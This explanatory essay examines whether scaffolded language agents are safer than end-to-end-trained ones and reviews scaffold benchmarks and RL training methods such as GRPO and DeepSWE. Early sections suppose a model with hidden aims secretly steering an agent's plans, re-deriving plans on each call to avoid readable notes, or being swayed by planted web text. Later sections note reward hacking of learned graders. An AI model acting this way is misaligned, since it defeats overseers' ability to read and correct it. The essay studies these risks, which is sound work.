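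Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison. He and Goldstein estimate in their paper how far the risk of losing control would fall, but neither he nor Yum estimates how much misuse would rise, so it remains unclear whether overall risk would fall. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both risks severe and find that, in principle, some ways of aligning AI need not increase misuse. Building a language agent that adopts whatever goal its owner types in doesn't seem to be one of those ways. The agent could refuse harmful goals if its model had learned to, but then the written goal would no longer be the only thing steering it.

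### When the file and the model disagree

Other critics doubted that the stored text would reveal what an agent was doing. One imagined a version of BabyAGI whose code writes down the opposite of every task and reverses it again when reading it back, so the file would list the opposite of what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that interpreting an agent's text requires knowing its code, but that the code always shows how to translate it. This is a fair answer for the scaffold, whose code people can read, but if the discrepancy arises inside the language model, there is no code to consult.

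There was already some evidence of such discrepancies. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably B, could sway GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, which would then write reasoning for B without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not worried, because language agents would not receive biased prompts and because GPT-4 did not make the same mistake when they tried similar prompts on it. But an agent's prompt fills up with text that nobody has vetted. If a box supplier claims on its website to have the lowest prices in the country, Auto-GPT copies the claim into a later prompt, where it could sway the model much as the hint about B did. Their informal test of GPT-4 doesn't rule this out.

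A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum asked how much information text could hold. People plan using everything their brains have learned, as well as any notes, while a language agent stores its beliefs and desires only as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that, on one account of the mind, people also reach beliefs through something like sentences. The reader was asking about the agent's ability to plan, but legibility seems the harder problem. On every call, the model draws on everything it learned in training, including many facts about suppliers and prices that aren't in the agent's files. The agent can therefore plan better than its notes would suggest, and the notes explain less of what it does.

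The published paper also discusses an agent in a situation that no human has met. In its example, a submarine mining the seabed out of contact with people comes across an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The authors admit that the agent might carry on mining, and that this could count as goal misgeneralization. They argue that a human might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable record of its reasons.

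### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise the most serious difficulty themselves. If a future model, which they call GPT-10, developed its own goals, it might answer an agent's request to plan a Valentine's Day party with a plan that secretly serves those goals. They consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its replies are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know what effect its answers would have. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

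A commenter on *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that training with human feedback had already begun to undermine the paper's case for safety. Such training scores stretches of behaviour much longer than one token, which, the commenter argued, in effect teaches the model that it is the basis for an agent. Kirk-Giannini replied that GPT-4 answers hundreds of thousands of unrelated prompts and forgets each one. To misuse an agent, it would have to work out that a given prompt came from one, plan how to manipulate it, and store the plan where the model could find it again but people could not.

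The reader thought that developers would soon remove these obstacles by training separate versions of their models to act as agents. A version trained that way, or told its purpose in the prompt, would not have to guess whether it was running as an agent. Another forum reader thought that even an ordinary model could tell, because a prompt that lists the ideas it would have tried first, and why each one failed, is a strong sign that a loop is running. The model would not have to hide any notes either. If similar prompts always led it to the same plan, it could work the plan out again on every call.

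I think this last reply is the strongest, because it shows that human-readable memory doesn't guard against a stable tendency in the model. It doesn't show that any model has such a tendency, and in 2023 there was little reason to think that GPT-4 did.

An attack could also make the model go wrong. The reader on the Alignment Forum recalled that Christiano, in earlier work on building capable systems out of many calls to a weaker one, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed resource-intensive defences. Language agents seemed to have no comparable defences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agreed that information security was important but thought its value did not depend on the type of agent. That is true for preventing software theft but less clearly true for defending against hostile text, since a language agent receives both its goal and its search results as text, often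 in the same prompt.

Their paper does propose some precautions. A trusted model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for danger, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommended the same plan, though this would help little if all ten shared a harmful aim. The most far-reaching suggestion is to keep the model at about the level of GPT-4 and improve the agent's memory, speed and tools instead. Like Christiano's hope for weaker models, this would work only if scaffolds could provide most of the further gains in ability.

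### Would developers choose this route?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to spread because they were more capable than competing systems, citing Voyager's success in Minecraft, and because people could talk to them in plain language. They also expected governments, companies and individuals to prefer systems that can explain themselves, and the safety benefits to attract investment. But they conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experiment, and that investment would go to agents trained by reinforcement learning if those did better. They suggested a compromise in which an agent keeps its written beliefs and desires but uses reinforcement learning for narrow skills, such as operating a particular tool.

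In the comments on *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, a reader raised the prospect of specially trained models. Kirk-Giannini replied that these were a different kind of system, and that the existence of more dangerous architectures did not refute the paper's argument that language agents could be safer. The reader accepted this but pointed out that the paper's estimate of the overall risk also assumes that language agents are the likely way forward, and added that it would not be easy to persuade everyone to build only those.

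Suppose the risk is zero if developers build AGI as language agents whose models have no aims of their own, and 10% otherwise. To bring the overall risk down to 1%, the safe case must have a 90% probability. The paper's claim requires about 81% on a modest reading and 99.5% on a strong one. The safe case also depends on two conditions: the models must have no aims of their own, and developers must build AGI as language agents. If these conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 95% to give the tenfold reduction. Christiano believed that end-to-end training would add little, which made the second condition easier to accept, because developers would then have had little reason to train agents in any other way.

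In late 2024, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* stated the condition explicitly. The essay appeared three months after OpenAI reported on o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The essayist worried about reinforcement learning that makes the underlying model more capable, but did not object to systems that call a language model many times, or to training with human feedback that makes a model more helpful without greatly increasing its abilities.

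## How well did the scaffolds of 2023 and 2024 work?

The scaffolds of 2023 and 2024 ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. Experiments with these scaffolds are poor evidence about what a scaffold adds to a model trained to act over many steps. But they are still relevant to the forecasts of 2023, which concerned these models and their near successors, and to the safety argument for language agents, which depended on scaffolds supplying a good part of the agents' ability.

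### Voyager in Minecraft

The best early evidence for the capability claim, that scaffolds would supply most of the ability to carry out long tasks, came from Voyager, the scaffold for playing Minecraft. The game has no set goal. Players gather materials and make better tools, moving from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager around GPT-4 without training the model further.

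One call to GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on the character's surroundings, its inventory, and the tasks it has already completed or failed. Another call writes a short program for the task, using ready-made functions for actions such as mining a block. The scaffold runs the program and sends the game's messages and any errors back to GPT-4, which revises the code. A separate call checks whether the program has completed the task and, if it hasn't, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the scaffold has GPT-4 propose a different task. When a program works, the scaffold saves it in a library, and later prompts include the five stored programs that best fit the new task.

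In 160 rounds of prompting in Minecraft, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as its rivals. It made a wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, while a version of Auto-GPT needed 92. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions, never made even a wooden tool. None of the rival scaffolds had been made for Minecraft, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them, and a team with a stake in Auto-GPT might have adapted it better.

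Wang and colleagues also changed parts of Voyager one at a time. When they chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them, Voyager found 93% fewer items. When they removed the model call that judged success, it found 73% fewer. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, so switching to the weaker model reduced the number by about 82%. In this game, changing the model mattered about as much as removing an important part of the scaffold.

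The two parts of the scaffold that mattered so much, choosing a task and checking the work, are themselves calls to GPT-4. The code only guarantees that those calls happen. A hand-designed task list did worse than the one GPT-4 made up as it went along. Much of what these experiments measured was therefore the model's own judgement, which the scaffold called on at the right moments.

The library shows more clearly what a scaffold can add. Wang and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, starting in a new world with an empty inventory. Auto-GPT failed all twelve attempts without Voyager's library and succeeded in four with it. GPT-4 had written the programs in the library, but without a scaffold to store them it would have had to write them again. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and in eleven without it, so the library mostly saved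 it time on these tasks.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

A scaffold's gain in Minecraft is hard to compare with a gain on a programming test, or with the gain from training a larger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with computation $C$ scores $p$ on a test, and that a scaffold raises the score to $p^*$. If a model would need training computation $C'$ to reach $p^*$ without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the computation would.

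Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain for agents at more than 10. The estimate is based on one scaffold, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), tested on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems that Andrew Ng also cited. LATS has the model write several candidate programs and runs them. It scores each program using the results, the model's own assessment and the model's reflections on earlier failures, then continues from the most promising. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a prompt that included a few examples. The figure of 10 comes from common estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published the amount for either model.

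LATS can take up to 80 times as much computation as a single answer, because it tries five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each candidate ($5 \times 8 \times 2 = 80$). Davidson and colleagues also estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test, but they had only two data points for estimating the effect of training compute, and they called the result very uncertain.

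Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for Voyager or for most other agent scaffolds. A bare language model can't play Minecraft at all, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match Voyager, and the ratio has no meaning. They suggested comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks instead, but found little data for this.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested whether elaborate scaffolds were responsible for high scores on HumanEval. They reran LATS and two other elaborate scaffolds alongside simpler methods. One simple method asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests that came with the problem. Another did the same but also raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, so that later attempts would differ more from the first. Over five runs on all 164 problems, the method that raised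 the temperature was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate scaffolds, while LATS cost more than 50 times as much to run.

Most of the cost in that comparison came from calls to GPT-4, so the result doesn't directly overturn the estimate for GPT-3.5. But it suggests that scaffolds, including the agent loop in Ng's figures, did well on HumanEval largely because they could test an answer and try again. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real problems in open-source software.

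Scaffolds made a large difference on SWE-bench. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of the benchmark with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. This tenfold improvement with the same model is better evidence for the capability claim than anything from HumanEval. Some of it probably comes from having a loop at all, since a model that can open files and run tests has an advantage over one that can't.

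### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave every model a loop and then changed one thing at a time. This separated the loop's contribution from that of everything else. METR wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after a safety evaluation, once people had improved its training or its scaffold.

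METR put together 195 tasks in 12 groups. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server, build a small website or copy a simple online game. In others, it had to answer hard science questions, which it could research on the web, or make rough numerical estimates offline. The groups that METR classed as question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the score. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

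The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, for running shell commands and Python programs. In this scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, even though METR had added an example of an agent at work to its prompt. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30±6%. The two models had the same pretraining, so the difference comes from OpenAI's post-training. That gain was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced scaffold.

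METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most advanced version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and the scaffold chose the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model had been trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions to predict how people would rate new ones. The success rate rose to 38±6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. It also did not come purely from scaffolding, because the reward model was a copy of the same language model with further training.

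METR also tested an August 2023 release of Auto-GPT and a LangChain agent that followed the ReAct pattern. Both did noticeably worse than the basic loop with the same model. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse. The 2024 experiment could not include LATS or similar scaffolds, because they need feedback on several submissions and the tasks allowed only one. For the trained models of 2025, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for the developers' own scaffolds over METR's default ones.

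The experiment's main weakness is the base model's low score. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely possible, which would shrink the 25-point gap. METR also never tried its better scaffolds on the base model, so nobody knows how much they could have made up for the missing post-training. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences. METR picked tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty for these agents, and it included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, had solved at least one task in the group.

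Other limitations could have concealed gains. METR could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed a limited kind of training. METR also did not try many obvious techniques, such as training the model on recordings of people doing the tasks. It warned that abilities OpenAI had not already worked on might have more room for easy improvement.

Even with these reservations, the result counts against the capability claim. Once the system had a simple loop, a year of improvements to the scaffold added much less than OpenAI's post-training had. But the result doesn't refute the training claim, that end-to-end training would add little. Paul Christiano had guessed that such training would matter less than RLHF, which OpenAI was already using. METR measured the effect of OpenAI's existing post-training, so at most its experiment shows how much end-to-end training would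 have to add to prove him wrong.

### A scaffold made for one kind of task

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect from changing the scaffold. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers from the code that came with them. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the medium level, it also has to run the code, but is given a file that sets up the necessary software. At the hard level, it has only the authors' instructions and must work out what to install and which command to run. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

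Siegel and colleagues tested Auto-GPT almost unchanged, and then a modified version they called CORE-Agent. The table shows the share of tasks each completed with GPT-4o and with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper model.

| Model and level | Auto-GPT | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easy | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, medium | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o, hard | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, easy | 8.9% | 44.4% |
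| GPT-4o-mini, medium | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, hard | 2.2% | 16.3% |

Small changes produced these gains. CORE-Agent's code checks that the agent has submitted a report in the right format, and its prompt contains hints, such as to work out which software packages a program needs before running it. The work took a few days, most of them spent reading records of failed runs. Much of the improvement thus came from people who had studied the task and written down what they learned.

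On the hard tasks, GPT-4o-mini with these hints did better than GPT-4o under Auto-GPT. Christiano hoped for this kind of substitution when he suggested that a good scaffold would let developers use a weaker model. However, someone would have to write new hints for every kind of work, because hints about installing software would not help an agent compare the prices of cardboard boxes.

The comparison on the hard tasks also rests on small numbers. The test set covered 45 papers, so Auto-GPT's 6.7% represents three tasks, and Siegel and colleagues ran it only once, whereas CORE-Agent's figures are averages over three runs. They also did not test a plain loop, which outperformed Auto-GPT in METR's experiment, so part of the threefold gap may be due to Auto-GPT's flaws rather than CORE-Agent's strengths. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need fewer adjustments of this kind, and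 the maintainers of the test's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, have since declared it solved.

### Small errors over many steps

Agents that seemed competent at each step still failed at whole tasks partly because errors compound. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$, so increasing $p$ from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 82%. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step has roughly even odds of completing a task of 13 or 14 steps, while one that is 99% reliable has roughly even odds of completing a task of 69 steps. A person watching the two agents for a few steps might not notice any difference.

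The calculation assumes that a single failed step ruins the task, which is often wrong. If an agent comparing box suppliers follows a dead link, it can go back and try another. Suppose it notices 80% of its errors and gets one retry after each, with the same 95% chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95$, or 98.8%, and it completes about 79% of 20-step tasks. Noticing and retrying failed steps then helps almost as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

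Voyager recovered from errors by using feedback from the game. When a program written by GPT-4 tried to make sticks without enough wood, the feedback showed that it needed two more planks, and the next version of the program collected them. Voyager could also set aside a task it was failing and return to it when it had better equipment.

The agents on CORE-Bench were much worse at recovering. On the hard tasks, they often tried to install the same software library repeatedly until they reached the spending limit. With CORE-Agent and GPT-4o, a successful attempt cost $0.54 on average and a failed one $2.59. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's success rate on the papers they had used for development rose only from 26% to 31%, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't change. The errors were not independent, since an agent that had failed at something once was likely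 to fail at it again in the same way. A scaffold can make the model try again, but the model has to work out what to do differently.

### Herd's explanation

After OpenAI introduced o1, Seth Herd commented under *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* on his 2023 forecast of large gains from scaffolds. He still expected agents built on language models to be the first transformative and dangerous AGIs, but wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than he had expected.

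Another obstacle was that agents without vision could not read web pages very well. Herd had assumed that a language model could work from a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, but this code is often a mess. Many of the easiest uses for agents involve the internet, so developers lost time working around pages that their agents could not read. By the time of his comment, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Astra and Mariner projects could process a page as an image. Siegel and colleagues had seen a cruder version of the problem on CORE-Bench. One of their agents went online to look up the software that a paper's code required and tried to open an account on the site that hosted the code, but it could not view the site because the pages needed JavaScript.

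Herd also noted that people had been more enthusiastic about making better models than about making better agents. Lack of effort might explain some of the disappointing results, though METR got only a modest gain after what it described as nontrivial work on its scaffolds.

His other explanation was that chain of thought had not worked as well by default as he expected. People rely heavily on step-by-step reasoning but seldom write all of it down, so the text used to train models contains too few examples of it. Herd thought this was why models such as o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed specialized training to reason better. He made this judgement after the fact and offered no measurements. But Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would add little had relied on models learning to reason by copying human chains of thought. If Herd is right, models had less to copy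 than Christiano supposed, so training had more to add.

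## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to act over many steps?

If Seth Herd was right that models had too few written examples of reasoning to learn from, one remedy was to give them more. Two research groups tried this for agents in October 2023, the same year Auto-GPT appeared. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) trained other models to reproduce 500 of GPT-4's successful attempts at answering questions with a search tool. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small openly available model, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for GPT-3.5. Both models ran in a ReAct loop before and after training. GPT-4 scored 42.0% in that loop with no extra training.

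In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) cited Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and objected that most work on agents went into prompts and frameworks for particular tasks. They trained Llama 2 models on 1,866 of GPT-4's successful attempts at six kinds of task, mixed with ordinary conversations. The largest model then did about as well as GPT-3.5 on kinds of agent task it had not been trained on.

These gains depended on having enough examples. When *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the FireAct method with only 162 recorded attempts, the trained model did worse on HotpotQA than the same model with six examples in its prompt. A scaffold that used the model's uncertainty, with no training, beat both.

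Imitation also needs a stronger model or a person to copy, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and a score for each one.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to compare three suppliers of cardboard boxes. The developer runs the model on the task eight times, and the attempts differ because sampling is random. A program then checks the file each attempt produces against prices the developer already knows, and scores it 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

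The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, defines the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

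A rare success counts for more than a common one. A successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only success in eight attempts, but +0.38 if seven of the eight succeed. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves some of the time. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, began with 10,000 tool-use tasks and kept about 2,000, partly by removing those that the model nearly always or never solved.

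Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that almost every attempt gets right or almost every attempt gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Together AI's programming agent, *DeepSWE* (2025), was trained without the division, which in the example would make the advantages +0.75 and −0.25.

To turn advantages into changes in the network, the algorithm uses a result called the policy gradient. Let $\tau$ be an attempt, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ after seeing everything in $s_t$. The average reward $J(\theta)$ increases fastest in the direction

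$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

which is the form that Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, use for agents. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the model's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for the results. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. So nobody needs a formula for what a search engine will return. It is enough to run the search.

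DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), replaces $R(\tau)$ with the advantage, which makes the estimate less noisy. It also limits how far one update can go. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. If the limit were 20%, the probability of a token from a successful attempt could rise from 10% to 12% before the incentive disappeared. The developer then discards the attempts, samples new ones from the adjusted model and repeats the process.

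### Learning to reason

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model trained this way to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning improved o1's chain of thought, and the model's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

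That comparison is between two products, so it does not isolate the effect of the training, and OpenAI did not publish its algorithm. Human-written code also still mattered. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when OpenAI's software chose which of its many candidate programs to submit, compared with an average of 156 if they had been submitted at random.

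DeepSeek published a fuller account in January 2025. Its researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They prompted the model to reason and then answer. A program rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format, but did not constrain how the model reasoned. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, totaling more than five million attempts.

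R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because this compares the same model before and after training, it is better evidence about training than OpenAI's. The low starting score may partly reflect base models' difficulty following any required format, which METR also encountered when it tested the GPT-4 base model.

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In DeepSeek's example, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and goes back over its steps.

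Nobody had programmed it to do this or rewarded checking in itself. The habit can still spread because of how the advantage is calculated. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a problem include a second look at the working, and that 40% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall success rate is 25%, as in the example of the eight attempts, so a success has an advantage of +1.73 and a failure −0.58. The attempts with a second look then have an average advantage of $0.4 \times 1.73 - 0.6 \times 0.58$, or about +0.35, and the others average about −0.35. Training therefore makes the tokens that begin a second look more likely, even though most attempts that contain one still fail. This only works if the model sometimes takes a second look before the training starts, so it remains unclear how much of the ability came from pretraining.

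R1-Zero was pretrained on a great deal of human reasoning, but its accuracy increased fivefold in a later stage of training that included no human reasoning to copy. At least for mathematics, this is hard to reconcile with Paul Christiano's view that models learned to reason by copying people and that end-to-end training would add little.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance.

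### From answers to actions

A mathematics problem ends when the model gives its answer. An agent's attempt also contains actions and their results, and each result affects what the agent should do next. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's history at step $t$ as

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

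where each $o$ is something the agent observes and each $a$ is something it does. In the supplier task, $o_0$ is the assignment, $a_0$ might be a web search, and $o_1$ is the list of results. The model chooses its next action on the basis of the whole history, and the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Apart from that, the algorithm is the same.

The developer has to leave tool results out of the training update, because the model did not write them. Together AI describes this as masking. The tokens a tool returns stay in the text the model reads, but training does not make them more or less likely. Without masking, a successful attempt would also train the model to write its own search results.

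The scaffold has to run during training too. Each round of DeepSWE's training ran 512 attempts at once, eight at each of 64 programming tasks, and each attempt had its own isolated copy of the software. The full run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

A model may need training before it benefits from access to tools. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, did worse when it could use a simulated computer than when it answered without one. After reinforcement learning in which it practised with the computer, it did better with the computer on most kinds of task, and it also improved at answering without one.

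### One score for hundreds of actions

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent wastes four steps on a dead link and then finishes the supplier comparison correctly, the update makes the wasted steps more likely along with the useful ones. If another agent finds all the right pages but then copies one price incorrectly, the update discourages its good searches too. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment.

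GRPO solves this problem by averaging over many attempts. Good searches appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training makes them more likely. But the more actions an attempt contains, the more of them have little to do with its outcome, and the noisier the training signal becomes. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, and a single score at the end carries very little information about any one of them.

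Developers have tried several partial remedies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that searches the web, gets a reward of $r \times \gamma^{T-i}$ for step $i$ of a correct attempt with $T$ steps, where $r$ is the reward for the outcome and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step would get 63% of the full reward in a correct ten-step attempt, but only 38% in a twenty-step one. This favours shorter attempts but doesn't identify the useful steps within them. Golubev and colleagues also reduce the reward for attempts that go on too long.

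An agent sometimes fixes a bug by its tenth step but, instead of submitting the fix, edits unrelated files until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, the reward also reinforces the aimless editing. Together AI found that such habits could build up until training collapsed, so it excluded every attempt that ended by hitting a limit. Only attempts the agent had submitted itself could earn a reward.

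Christiano preferred process-based rewards, which would deal with credit assignment directly but need an overseer who can judge every action reliably. All three projects rewarded outcomes instead.

### Why checkable tasks came first

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, used Sudoku to explain when thinking longer helps. He said that a solver could go through many possibilities and would easily recognize the right one. Problems like this also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can score millions of attempts consistently and with little computation for each. Examples include mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests.

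The alternative is a learned grader, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Over millions of attempts, a model is likely to produce some answers that a flawed grader overrates, and the algorithm then makes those answers more common. DeepSeek did use learned graders for general requests, which no simple rule can check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer risked this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking.

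Even programming tasks need a lot of preparation before their scores are reliable. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks drawn from public software projects and kept 7,249. They discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs, tasks with unclear descriptions, and tasks that an agent could pass only by guessing a function's name. The supplier task would need similar care to keep the model from learning to invent suppliers.

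Some developers have used tasks with checkable answers to make scoring more accurate on other tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes a model that grades answers to open-ended requests. The company keeps updating this model on tasks with verifiable answers to improve its judgement.

### The same scaffold before and after training

Golubev and colleagues measured what training adds to an agent by keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model. Their scaffold was modelled on SWE-agent, an earlier one for repairing software, and let the model run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with 72 billion parameters. They had it attempt each training task ten times and trained it to imitate its 6,548 successful attempts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in two stages, allowing longer attempts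 in the second.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent solved with one attempt at each. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench problems that have been checked, and the other two columns cover newer tasks the team kept out of training.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, May | New tasks, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
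| After reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| After reinforcement learning with longer attempts | 39.0 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the rise from 11.4% to 39.0%. The original model failed mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands, and imitation corrected much of that. The last stage also doubled the number of turns the agent could take, and it improved results on SWE-bench Verified but hardly at all on the newer tasks. The step from 20.5% to 35.7% is the best measure of reinforcement learning's effect, because the limit on text length did not change.

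DeepSWE gives a similar result without the imitation stage. Together AI and the Agentica team trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. They had excluded tasks from the software projects used in the benchmark, so the agent could not have memorized those projects during this training. They also report anecdotally that the agent began to think through unusual inputs and look for a project's existing tests before submitting, and that it used about 2,000 tokens to locate a bug but 100 to 200 for a routine step such as scrolling through a file.

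DeepSWE scores 42% when it makes one attempt at each problem, and this is the figure that measures the agent's own training. It is only slightly above the 40.2% of SWE-Agent-LM, a model of the same size that learned by imitating a stronger one, though the two ran in different scaffolds. DeepSWE's headline figure of 59% comes from running the agent 16 times on each problem and choosing the best attempt with the help of another trained model and extra tests.

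Reinforcement learning does not reliably improve an agent unless the starting model and the tasks suit each other. Several of Together AI's other attempts failed. When the team started with versions of Qwen3 that had first been trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude, reinforcement learning brought no improvement after 100 steps. Two other collections of training tasks also gave disappointing results, often because every attempt at a task failed, which makes every advantage zero.

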